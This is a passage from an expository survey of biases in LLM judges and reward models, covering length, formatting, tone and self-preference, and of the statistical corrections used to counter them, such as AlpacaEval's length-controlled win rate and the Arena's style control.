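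Xu and colleagues found that unfavourable cues lowered the scores given by seven judge models more than favourable cues raised them. The average gain across five kinds of favourable cue, such as a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer, ranged from 0.02 points with GPT-4.1 to 0.24 with Llama-3.1-8B. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, lowered scores by between 0.36 and 0.94 points, and GPT-4.1 was again the least affected.

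Telling a judge to ignore length may not help. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges pairs of maths answers that tested for a preference for longer text. Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, chose the right answer in 76.4 percent of pairs, and in 75.4 percent when warned about length bias. When it reviewed its verdict for length bias and then decided again, it chose the right answer in 91.6 percent. Shen's similar instruction to GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4's verdicts were free of length bias.

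### Formatting, confidence and tone

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown when the content was the same. To find out whether Markdown made the answers easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average. On the same pairs, the four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, the fifth judge, 53 percent. The human figure is rough because the sample was so small, but most of the gaps between it and the judges' figures are large.

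Zhou and colleagues used a harder test, in which the formatted, longer or more confident answer was the worse one. The table gives the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident wording | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 22.3 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
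| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 | 45.5 | 32.7 |

The larger general models were far more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was often used to rate training data in 2023. Auto-J, a model fine-tuned for judging, did even worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all four features.

These percentages exaggerate the damage to the strongest judges, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude's 4,504 verdicts became wrong and 291 became right, which lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a drop of more than 21 percentage points.

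In the tests by Yin and colleagues, judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. For the confidence and formatting tests, a language model made the wrong answer assertive or neatly formatted, and made the right one hesitant or plain. The percentages of right choices were:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident wording | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
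| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 86.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 78.9 |

Without scores on the unaltered answers, these figures don't measure how much the rewriting changed the results. They do show that formatting misled Claude Opus 4.6 in at most 2.4 percent of cases.

The tests measured different things, which helps explain why this result looks inconsistent with Claude Sonnet 4's strong preference for Markdown. Soumik's pairs had equal content, so formatting could decide the result, whereas Yin and colleagues' pairs each included a wrong answer whose mistake a capable judge could find. The different Claude versions may also account for some of the gap. Two chat models often both give acceptable answers to everyday requests, which is closer to Soumik's test, so formatting could change a win rate considerably even if the judge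 rarely prefers a wrong answer.

### A few hundred examples can bias a reward model

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on preference data and use it to choose training answers or guide preference optimisation. If it learns to give higher scores to answers with bullet points, that bias can carry over to every chat model trained with it.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer a format. They started with a preference dataset of at most 71,600 pairs and deleted every example containing the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format, with the formatted one marked as better. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on this data and tested how often it preferred the formatted version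 of an answer, counting ties as half a win.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70 percent is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, a fifth of that produced most of the effect. These pairs had an unusually strong effect because their answers differed only in format. In ordinary preference data, answers that differ in format also differ in content in many ways, so the same number of pairs in which the formatted answer was preferred would probably have a weaker effect.

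Zhang and colleagues measured the preference for emojis in existing judges, although they did not add biased emoji data. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for the second version of AlpacaEval, preferred the version with emojis 86.75 percent of the time, the one with bold text 89.5 percent and the one with a list 75.75 percent. Reward models varied more. One, FsfairX, preferred bold text 95.5 percent of the time but emojis only 15 percent.

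The bias carried over into chat models. Llama-3-8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and preference optimisation increased both, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. The bias grew more when the reward model scored new answers that the chat model generated during training, because adding bullets raises the score more easily than improving the content does.

Deleting all formatted examples is a poor remedy. In one test it removed 57 percent of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that learned separate scores for quality and format. The standard version scored bold text higher 89 percent of the time and the corrected one 54.5 percent, with little change in accuracy. When they ranked eight chat systems with a corrected reward model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places to first and Llama-3-70B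 fell three places to fifth.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by taking the rate at which a model picks its own answers over another model's and subtracting the rate at which a panel of three other models picks those same answers. The subtraction is needed because a good model's answers should win often. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 percent of the time, while the panel chose them 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen showed no self-preference. On a sample of 100 pairs from two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators 74 percent of the time.

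Small models seemed to favour themselves most, but the large figure for the smallest model is doubtful evidence of self-preference. When the models judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, Qwen2.5-0.5B's excess was 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-14B's was 2.1. A very weak judge may be choosing almost at random. It would then give itself about half of the wins against a much better opponent, far more than it deserves, even if it recognised nothing about its own text.

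Two further experiments tie the effect more closely to style. In the first, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same engaging style. The excess for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, although rewriting may also have made the better answer easier to identify. In the second, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset of conversations, which apparently weakened each model's preference for its own answers. When these two models judged each other, their excesses were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the companies' own chat versions.

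For distilled chat models, the judge usually scores a student's answers and not its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours students that it taught. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, trained separate students on each set of answers, and then used the three teachers as judges. Let $w_{ii}$ be the win rate that teacher $i$ gives its own student against the student of teacher $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the win rate that teacher $j$ gives the same student. The relative advantage of having one's own teacher as judge is

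$$e_i = \frac{w_{ii} - \bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i}, \qquad \bar{w}_i = \frac{w_{ii} + w_{ij}}{2}$$

The leakage score is the average of this advantage across the two students. If the students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 60 percent of the wins, the score is 20 percent.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-14B, AlpacaEval |
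|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If two students were equally good, the highest score, 37.1 percent, would mean that each teacher gave its own student about 69 percent of the wins. Swapping the judge would then reverse the ranking. A much better student could stay ahead under both judges, but its margin would still change.

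The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may mean that the two teachers write in similar ways or prefer the same kinds of answers, so that neither had a distinctive style to reward in its own student. Every comparison with a large score involved Gemini, so one unusual style may have produced most of the effect. The leakage score also can't separate an unfair advantage from a legitimate difference in which answers the teachers prefer. A teacher that rates thorough answers higher will write thorough answers and also reward them in any student.

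Leakage may also have raised GPT4-Alpaca's win rate, since GPT-4 was both its teacher and its judge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, leakage grew with the share of training answers from the related teacher. It was also highest in the smallest students they tested, perhaps because small models learn recurring features such as format more readily than content.

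## Statistical correction of automatic win rates for length

A statistical correction for length needs only the verdicts that a judge has already given. Rewriting answers can reveal what the judge rewards, but it would be expensive to rewrite and re-judge every answer on a leaderboard of more than a hundred models. The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues developed for AlpacaEval in 2024. It estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference model's.

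### How the length-controlled win rate works

For each instruction $x$, the judge gives a probability that the answer of the candidate model $m$ is better than that of the reference model $b$. Dubois and colleagues approximate these probabilities with a logistic regression that adds up three terms:

$$q_x = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

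The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 becomes 50 percent, and a positive sum more than that.

- The model term is the candidate's general advantage or disadvantage against the reference model.
- In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ is the strength of the link between length and the judge's preference.
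- In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference model, and the $\psi$ values allow this difficulty to matter more for some candidates than for others. The reference model might be especially good at programming, for example. Without this term, such differences would add noise and make the estimated effect of length less precise.

Dividing by $s$ puts length differences on a common scale, whether a model's answers vary by 50 characters or by 2,000. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means the two answers are equally long.

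The function $\tanh$ is nearly linear around zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1. Dubois and colleagues chose it because extra length should have strongly diminishing returns. An extra 200 words probably sway a judge more when the rival answer has 100 words than when both answers already have over 1,000. The choice also preserves two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50 percent, and if one model beats another 70 percent of the time, the other wins 30 percent.

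To get the corrected rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average what remains over all $N$ instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.8, there is no instruction term, and the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.21, which gives a win probability of about 55 percent. Removing the length term leaves −0.4 and lowers the probability to about 40 percent, so the candidate is no longer expected to win. If its answer were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected probability would be only 59 percent, compared with 77 percent without $\tanh$.

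### Fitting the regression and guarding against cheats

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all models together. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the models already on it.

Because of this separate fitting, the length coefficient comes from variation within a single model's answers. The regression compares instructions on which the candidate wrote much more than the reference model with instructions on which it wrote about the same or less. If a candidate always wrote more than the reference model by a similar amount, its length term would be nearly constant. The regression could then hardly distinguish the effect of length from the candidate's general strength, and the corrected rate would be a guess about answers of a length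 the candidate never wrote.

A developer could also exploit the correction by keeping only the answers that are much better than the reference model's and similar in length, and cutting all the others down to a few characters. The shortened answers lose, so losing correlates almost perfectly with being short. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the corrected rate was 25.9 percent.

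They added regularisation, a small penalty on large values of $\phi$. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what is left. The corrected rate of the truncated answers fell to 12.2 percent, and ordinary models' scores hardly changed. Even without the penalty, truncation would not have helped GPT-4, whose three versions on the leaderboard had corrected rates between 30.2 and 38.1 percent with their answers intact.

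### Does the correction work?

Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer the AlpacaEval instructions three times: normally, as concisely as possible, and with as much detail as possible. A score that measures ability should not change much with the level of detail requested.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
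|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the range shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. The correction had less effect on the other four models. Claude 2.1's verbose answers won 2.7 times as often as its concise ones before the correction and 1.7 times as often after it. For Alpaca 7B, the ratio did not fall. The remaining variation may be legitimate, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful, or the correction may be too weak for these models.

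The second check compared AlpacaEval's ranking with the Arena's. Over 38 models, correcting the win rates raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With the correction, proprietary models mostly moved up because they wrote shorter answers, while several open models trained with preference optimisation moved down.

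The figure of 0.98 also reflects the wide range of models on the 2024 leaderboard, from very weak to very strong, which made them easy for a judge to rank. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, tested current judges on the 20 models with the most votes in a recent set of Arena data. With AlpacaEval's judging prompt, the rank correlation was 0.73, with a 95 percent interval from 0.37 to 0.91. They attribute the lower correlation to the models being stronger and much closer together. They also used only 100 instructions, which adds noise.

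### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that AlpacaEval users had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the candidate's response is longer than the reference model's and one for instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

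| Score | Variation across the three prompts | Rank correlation with the Arena | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

Length balancing fails when one group is small. If a model writes more than the reference on only 15 of 805 instructions, those 15 determine half of its score. Truncating most of a model's answers exploits this, because a few good long answers can then outweigh hundreds of truncated ones. Length normalisation did surprisingly well and was harder to game, but it no longer produces a win rate, so a score of 50 doesn't necessarily mean that two models are equally good.

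AlpacaEval's regression requires data on which model wrote each answer and which instruction it responds to. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a correction, mainly for reward models, that doesn't require this data. The method estimates the average score a reward model gives to answers of about the same length, and subtracts it from each answer's score. For eight reward models with a strong length bias, the variation across concise, normal and verbose prompts was 9.0 to 11.8 percent with this method, compared with 9.5 to 18.3 percent with AlpacaEval's regression. Agreement with the Arena was similar for the two methods.

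Huang and colleagues also tested the simplest correction, which deducts a fixed amount per character. It worked much less reliably because reward models use different scales, so a deduction that hardly affects one model can bias another toward short answers.

### When length carries real quality

None of these methods can determine why a judge preferred a longer answer. If the extra text contained a useful warning or a second solution, the preference was reasonable, but the regression still assigns it to the length term. A model may also write more on subjects it handles well. Its longer answers would then win because they are better informed, and the correction would remove part of that advantage. Huang and colleagues state that their method assumes the true difference in quality between two answers is zero on average, whatever their lengths.

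That assumption is doubtful in fields where a good answer has to be thorough. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and asked 51 practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. The better versions were usually longer, so the researchers had the model regenerate the weaker version with the length order reversed and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance was associated with length.

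Yang and colleagues do not call this a bias. A careful legal analysis needs space to cover exceptions and competing readings. Correcting to equal length would remove most of the lawyers' preference, although some of it was probably justified. The estimate assumes that the better version gains exactly as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter, and that the regenerated versions differ from the old ones only in length.

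Human ratings of GPT-4 Turbo's answers are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues gave the model three prompts and compared each set of answers with its normal ones. In the "quality enhancement" prompt, they asked for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed.

| Prompt | Win rate from human raters (%) | Raw win rate from GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
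| Concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 |

The raw rates are within about five points of the human ones, while the corrected rates differ by up to 24. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But Dubois and colleagues meant the corrected rate to estimate preferences between answers of equal length, so it should differ from the human figures if people also reward length. The table does show that the correction can remove an entire improvement. Human raters clearly preferred the answers written under the quality enhancement prompt, but the corrected rate puts them level with the normal ones.

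Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison among their method's limitations, as a simplifying assumption about what benchmark users want to know. The raw rate is more useful to a developer who wants to know which answers people will pick. The corrected rate is more useful for checking whether a rise in win rate came with anything besides longer answers.

The correction lowers a model's score only if the judge preferred the model more often where its answers were longer relative to the reference model's. The formula contains no fixed deduction for length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a model that did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval after preference optimisation with GPT-4o as the judge. It suggests that the correction had penalised the model's answers, which were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparable model, but the extra length alone would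 not have lowered the score.

### The Arena as a yardstick

The main evidence that the correction improves AlpacaEval is that the corrected win rates agree more closely with the Arena, where voters may also favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features and miss factual errors.

This makes it puzzling that removing the effect of length brought the ranking closer to the votes. A likely explanation is that the reason for the extra length matters. When a single good model is asked to write more, it usually adds information, which people value. But some models on the public leaderboard had become wordy because their training rewarded length, and GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured their padding more than Arena voters did.

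Huang and colleagues compared corrected rankings with two versions of the Arena's ranking, one of which the Arena had adjusted for length. The corrected rankings usually agreed more closely with the adjusted version. This is some evidence that the correction does more than reproduce voters' preferences, but both the correction and the Arena's adjustment rest on the assumption that length should not count.

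A different kind of correction aims directly at human preference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the win rate $p$ that an imperfect judge reports as

$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the candidate, $q_1$ is how often the judge agrees with them in those cases, and $q_0$ is how often it agrees when they prefer the reference model. With invented values of $\pi = 0.4$, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the judge reports a win rate of 54 percent for a model that people prefer only 40 percent of the time. Someone who has measured $q_1$ and $q_0$ on a sample of human votes can solve the equation for $\pi$.

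This method keeps any human preference for length. It also needs fresh human votes for each kind of model, because a judge that favours long answers has a higher $q_1$ and a lower $q_0$ for a wordy candidate than for a terse one.

### Scores that still move with length

Even after correction, a developer can raise a model's score by choosing the right answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained to obey word limits varied between 23 and 29 percent as the limits changed. At the best length, this small model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, while the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9 percent. Some of the variation may be fair, because a model must drop useful content to fit an answer into a tenth of the usual space. But a difference of a few points between two models could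 come entirely from a better choice of length.

The paper's broader objection is that many requests have no correct length. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff may want two sentences or several pages. The paper proposes putting a word limit in the request. For each AlpacaEval instruction, the shortest of three strong models' answers sets the limit and serves as the reference. A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically.

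Setting word limits reverses the order of the two models. On the ordinary benchmark, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo has a length-controlled win rate of 55.0 percent, against 34.4 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With word limits, GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2 percent of comparisons and Llama 38.5, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3 percent of the time and Llama only 10.2 percent. Among answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58 percent and Llama about 43. The test removes the incentive to pad, but it measures the ability to count words as well as answer quality.

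### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues prefer to make lengths similar before the judge sees the answers. They base their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, on a theory of what a win rate measures, in which they divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. They measure information mass, which usually grows with length, by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of an answer's content can't be predicted from the request.

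They tested the two parts separately on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. An answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, had a win rate below 50 percent against a single copy. Illogical, biased or toxic answers with about as much information as the normal ones also lost to them, while answers written to be especially logical won. When the prompt varied only the amount of detail, detailed answers beat normal ones and normal ones beat concise ones. This suggests that the information in a long answer raises its win rate with GPT-4 Turbo more than the length itself does. But the measure of information doesn't separate what a user needs from what they don't.

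AdapAlpaca works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one for each range of 200 words from 0–200 up to 800–1,000.
2. The candidate model answers the instruction without any limit.
3. The judge compares the candidate's answer with the reference answer from the same range.

For the concise, detailed and quality enhancement prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates on AdapAlpaca were within about one point of those from human raters. But the concise answers won only 29.56 percent of human comparisons, even though the same model wrote both answers. The length ranges are wide enough that a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one, so the human raters may still have been responding to length.

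Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of the gain from preference optimisation comes from length. They tested Ai2's open Tülu 2 chat models before and after DPO, a common preference optimisation method.

| Model | Average words | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | AdapAlpaca win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 204 | 3.60 | 5.84 |
| Tülu 2 7B with DPO | 283 | 8.33 | 9.04 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 193 | 4.35 | 8.07 |
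| Tülu 2 13B with DPO | 277 | 10.82 | 13.17 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 184 | 7.34 | 10.94 |
| Tülu 2 70B with DPO | 267 | 15.67 | 17.90 |

DPO made the answers about 40 percent longer and raised the win rate on both benchmarks. With references of similar length, the gain shrank from 4.73 to 3.20 points for the smallest model, from 6.47 to 5.10 for the middle one, and from 8.33 to 6.96 for the largest. By this count, length accounts for between a sixth and a third of the gain.

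Percentage points probably understate length's share of the gain. All three models start from a higher win rate on AdapAlpaca, and near the bottom of the scale, a higher start makes the same gain in points easier to achieve. On the log-odds scale that the logistic regression uses, the gain shrinks by 47, 44 and 33 percent for the three model sizes. Length therefore seems to explain a third to a half of the gain, and most of the rest is presumably real improvement, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

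Matching lengths, however, does not penalise a model for padding its answers and wasting the reader's time. If a model answers a simple question with 700 words, the judge compares its answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo had to stretch to a similar length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or shortening a reference answer can change its quality. They also used GPT-4 Turbo both to write the references and to judge the answers.

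### Corrections in use in 2026

Papers on training methods still commonly report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, usually next to the raw rate. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports both for a new form of preference optimisation. Researchers also apply the formula to other tasks, such as translation. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the raw and corrected rates agree within one or two points, presumably because two translations of the same text seldom differ much in length.

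Arena-Hard, the benchmark of 500 difficult requests that Feuer and colleagues used for their rewriting experiment, now has a built-in correction. According to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the official configuration in the second version's documentation is Gemini 2.5 with style control. Style control covers both formatting and length, as it does on the Arena itself, where it has been the default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026).

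Researchers can also correct Arena-Hard scores for length alone. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does this to compare ways of keeping answers short during reinforcement learning. It recalculates the scores from the same answers and verdicts, so only the correction could change the ranking. The paper's own method still ranked above two other ways of limiting length.

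No length correction removes the noise in a judge's verdicts. Yorke ran Arena-Hard three times on the same day with identical answers, instructions and judge (GPT-4.1). Between any two runs, about a fifth of the requests switched between a win and a loss or tie. These changes mostly cancelled out, and the average score moved by only about a point. But with Arena-Hard's official scoring method, that was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini from 11th place to 7th and back to 11th among 28 models.

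The length coefficient describes one judge's response to one model's answers, so an evaluator who changes the judge has to fit the regression again. This has become a practical problem because companies retire old models, including GPT-4o. Lushtaku and colleagues built JudgeArena partly for this reason, to run AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and other benchmarks with open judges that nobody can withdraw. Its scores are not comparable with those on the original leaderboards.

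## Human votes and the correction for style

AlpacaEval's developers checked their length correction against the Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes. But length and layout also influence people, so the Arena's developers added a correction to their own ratings. It works much like AlpacaEval's regression, but it also adjusts for formatting and uses human votes instead of an LLM judge's preferences.

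### From votes to ratings

The Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Each chat model $m$ has a strength $\beta_m$, and the probability that a voter prefers model $A$ to model $B$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in AlpacaEval's regression. Two equally strong models each win half of the votes. If $A$'s strength is 0.4 higher, it wins about 60 percent. The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and rescales them to chess-style ratings. A win against a strong opponent counts for more than one against a weak opponent, so two models' ratings can be compared even if users never voted on them as a pair.

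LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 in *Does style matter?* It adds four terms to the formula, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}\right)$$

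Here $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in $A$'s answer, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with the votes. One regression estimates all the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values. The style-controlled rating uses only the $\beta$ values, so it compares models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Dividing by the sum makes each difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens comes to 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

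AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, which works badly for a model that always writes much more than its rivals. The Arena fits one coefficient for all models, so the estimate also draws on votes on other models. But a shared coefficient adjusts for every model's extra words in the same way, whether they are padding or useful detail.

LMSYS ran the regression with different sets of features and got these coefficients:

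| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent, while one unit of extra lists raises it only to 50.8 percent. If $A$ wins 60 percent of its votes against $B$ with answers that are always one unit longer, then under the formula it would win about 54 percent at equal length.

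LMSYS doesn't define the unit. "Normalise" usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which fits its remark that normalising makes the coefficients comparable. One unit would then be one standard deviation of the proportional difference across all votes. If that standard deviation were 0.3 (an invented figure), one unit would mean an answer nearly twice as long as the other. The unit can hardly be the raw proportional difference, because that reaches 1 only when the other answer is empty.

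The list coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Voters therefore seem to respond mainly to length. In Soumik's tests, by contrast, several LLM judges strongly preferred Markdown even when the content was the same.

### Which models rose and fell

Five models shared sixth place before the correction because the Arena gave models the same rank when their confidence intervals overlapped. Four of them appear at the top of this table, which gives each model's overall rank in August 2024.

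| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Athene-70B | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, which fell furthest in the table, are small versions of larger models. One might expect a polished style to hide a gap in ability in such models, although votes can't show how OpenAI and xAI trained these two. A large model, an early preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, also dropped, from 11th to 18th. The changes were similar on harder requests, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

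Style control doesn't systematically lower the rankings of open models. Of the three open-weight models in the table, Mistral Large 2 rose three places, Athene-70B fell one and Llama-3.1-405B stayed where it was. LMSYS lists Llama among the models that rose substantially, but in the overall ranking it reached fourth place only when the regression ignored length. On harder requests, it rose from fourth to third with the full correction. Several open models fell when AlpacaEval introduced its correction, but preference optimisation had made those models wordy.

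A small change in a model's rating can produce a large change in its rank when many models have similar ratings. Partly for this reason, Arena replaced shared ranks in November 2025 with a unique rank and a range of plausible ranks for each model (*Ranking method*).

### Tone and emojis

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and tone to the correction. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Chen and colleagues also ran the regression without controlling for length and formatting.

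| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The length coefficient had hardly changed in eight months. Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, but by a smaller margin once the regression accounted for length and formatting. Emojis had almost no effect of their own, whereas GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred answers with emojis in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

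The raw win rates look more dramatic. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 percent of votes, and very negative answers beat merely negative ones in 65 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second result comes from users who ask a model to insult them and are disappointed when the insults are mild. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. If the better models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, some of the apparent effect of tone would be due to their ability.

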